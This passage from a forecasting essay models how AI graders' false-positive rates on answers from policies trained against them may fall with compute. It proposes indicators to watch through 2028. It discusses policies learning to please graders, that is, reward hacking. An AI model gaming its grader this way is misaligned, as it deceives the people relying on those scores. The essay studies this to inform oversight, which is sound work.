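The answer depends far more on s than on the growth of compute, and existing data give only rough hints about s. Wang's Qwen judges with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters differ about fivefold in pretraining compute. Scaled to a tenfold increase, the difference in their false-positive rates implies a fall by a factor of about 4 on ordinary answers, but only 2.3 to 2.9 on answers found by training. In Zhou's tests on trained answers, the difference between judges with 8 and 14 billion parameters implies a factor of about 1.4. All the false-positive rates behind these estimates are far above 5%, and some are so close to 100% that they could hardly rise further,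 which distorts the slope.

The rate may also stop falling. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted models' failures on math problems with a curve that includes a floor, and the same form could describe a grader:

f = E + A / C^α,

where C is pretraining compute, E is the error that no amount of compute removes, and α is log₁₀(s) when E is zero. Sceptics can be read as claiming that E is well above 0.05% on answers found by training. If E is 1%, the wait is endless at any rate of growth.

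To estimate E and α, researchers need the false-positive rates of at least four or five graders from one family, measured on answers from policies trained against those graders. Some of the graders must be large. Schaeffer and colleagues could reliably predict their largest model's results from models that used less compute only when the fit included models with at least about a hundredth of its compute. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge probably used less than a ten-thousandth of the compute that a frontier model will use in 2030, so experiments like Wang's can't support a forecast that far ahead.

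### Signs to watch through 2028

If compute grows fivefold a year, it will be about 36 times higher at the end of 2028 than in October 2026. A grader that accepted 5% of wrong answers in October 2026 would then accept about 17 out of 1,000 if each tenfold increase in compute halves that rate, and one or two if each increase cuts it tenfold. If compute grows only 2.5-fold a year, the grader would accept about 27 in the first case and 6 in the second. A public test of modest size could therefore distinguish these two rates of improvement within about two years, provided that the wrong answers come from policies trained against the grader.

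Outsiders can also watch for less direct signs:

- A developer reports false-positive rates on such answers for two generations of its models. A fall of five times or more should move the reader strongly towards the optimists, and a fall of less than half towards the sceptics. A fall on ordinary answers alone should barely move anyone.
- Mathematicians formalize or refute more of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, many of whose main results had no Lean proof when they came out. Anyone can save graders' verdicts on these proofs now. If almost none of the proofs that graders passed turn out to need serious repair, that favours the optimists, and if one in ten does, the sceptics. This is a moderate sign, because the manuscripts' model may never have trained against those graders.
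- Developers disclose how long they train against a model grader before they collect new expert judgments. Longer intervals on hard open-ended tasks favour the optimists. Shorter ones favour the sceptics, unless the company has simply moved to harder tasks.
- Blind human comparisons and automated scores appear for the same open-ended work. If the automated scores rise faster with each new model, policies are probably learning to please graders, which favours the sceptics. If the two rise together, that favours the optimists.
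- Laboratories run experiments from AI-written plans and publish the failures. A strong link between graders' scores and results would favour the optimists, especially if it held for the plans with the highest scores, where overrated ones should collect.
- Companies replace model graders with formal proofs, simulations and other programs, even where this costs more. That would favour the sceptics slightly, although a developer may prefer a program for its speed.
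- Spending on expert graders changes. This is the weakest sign, because better graders could reduce the need for experts in old fields while companies hire more of them to check graders in new ones.
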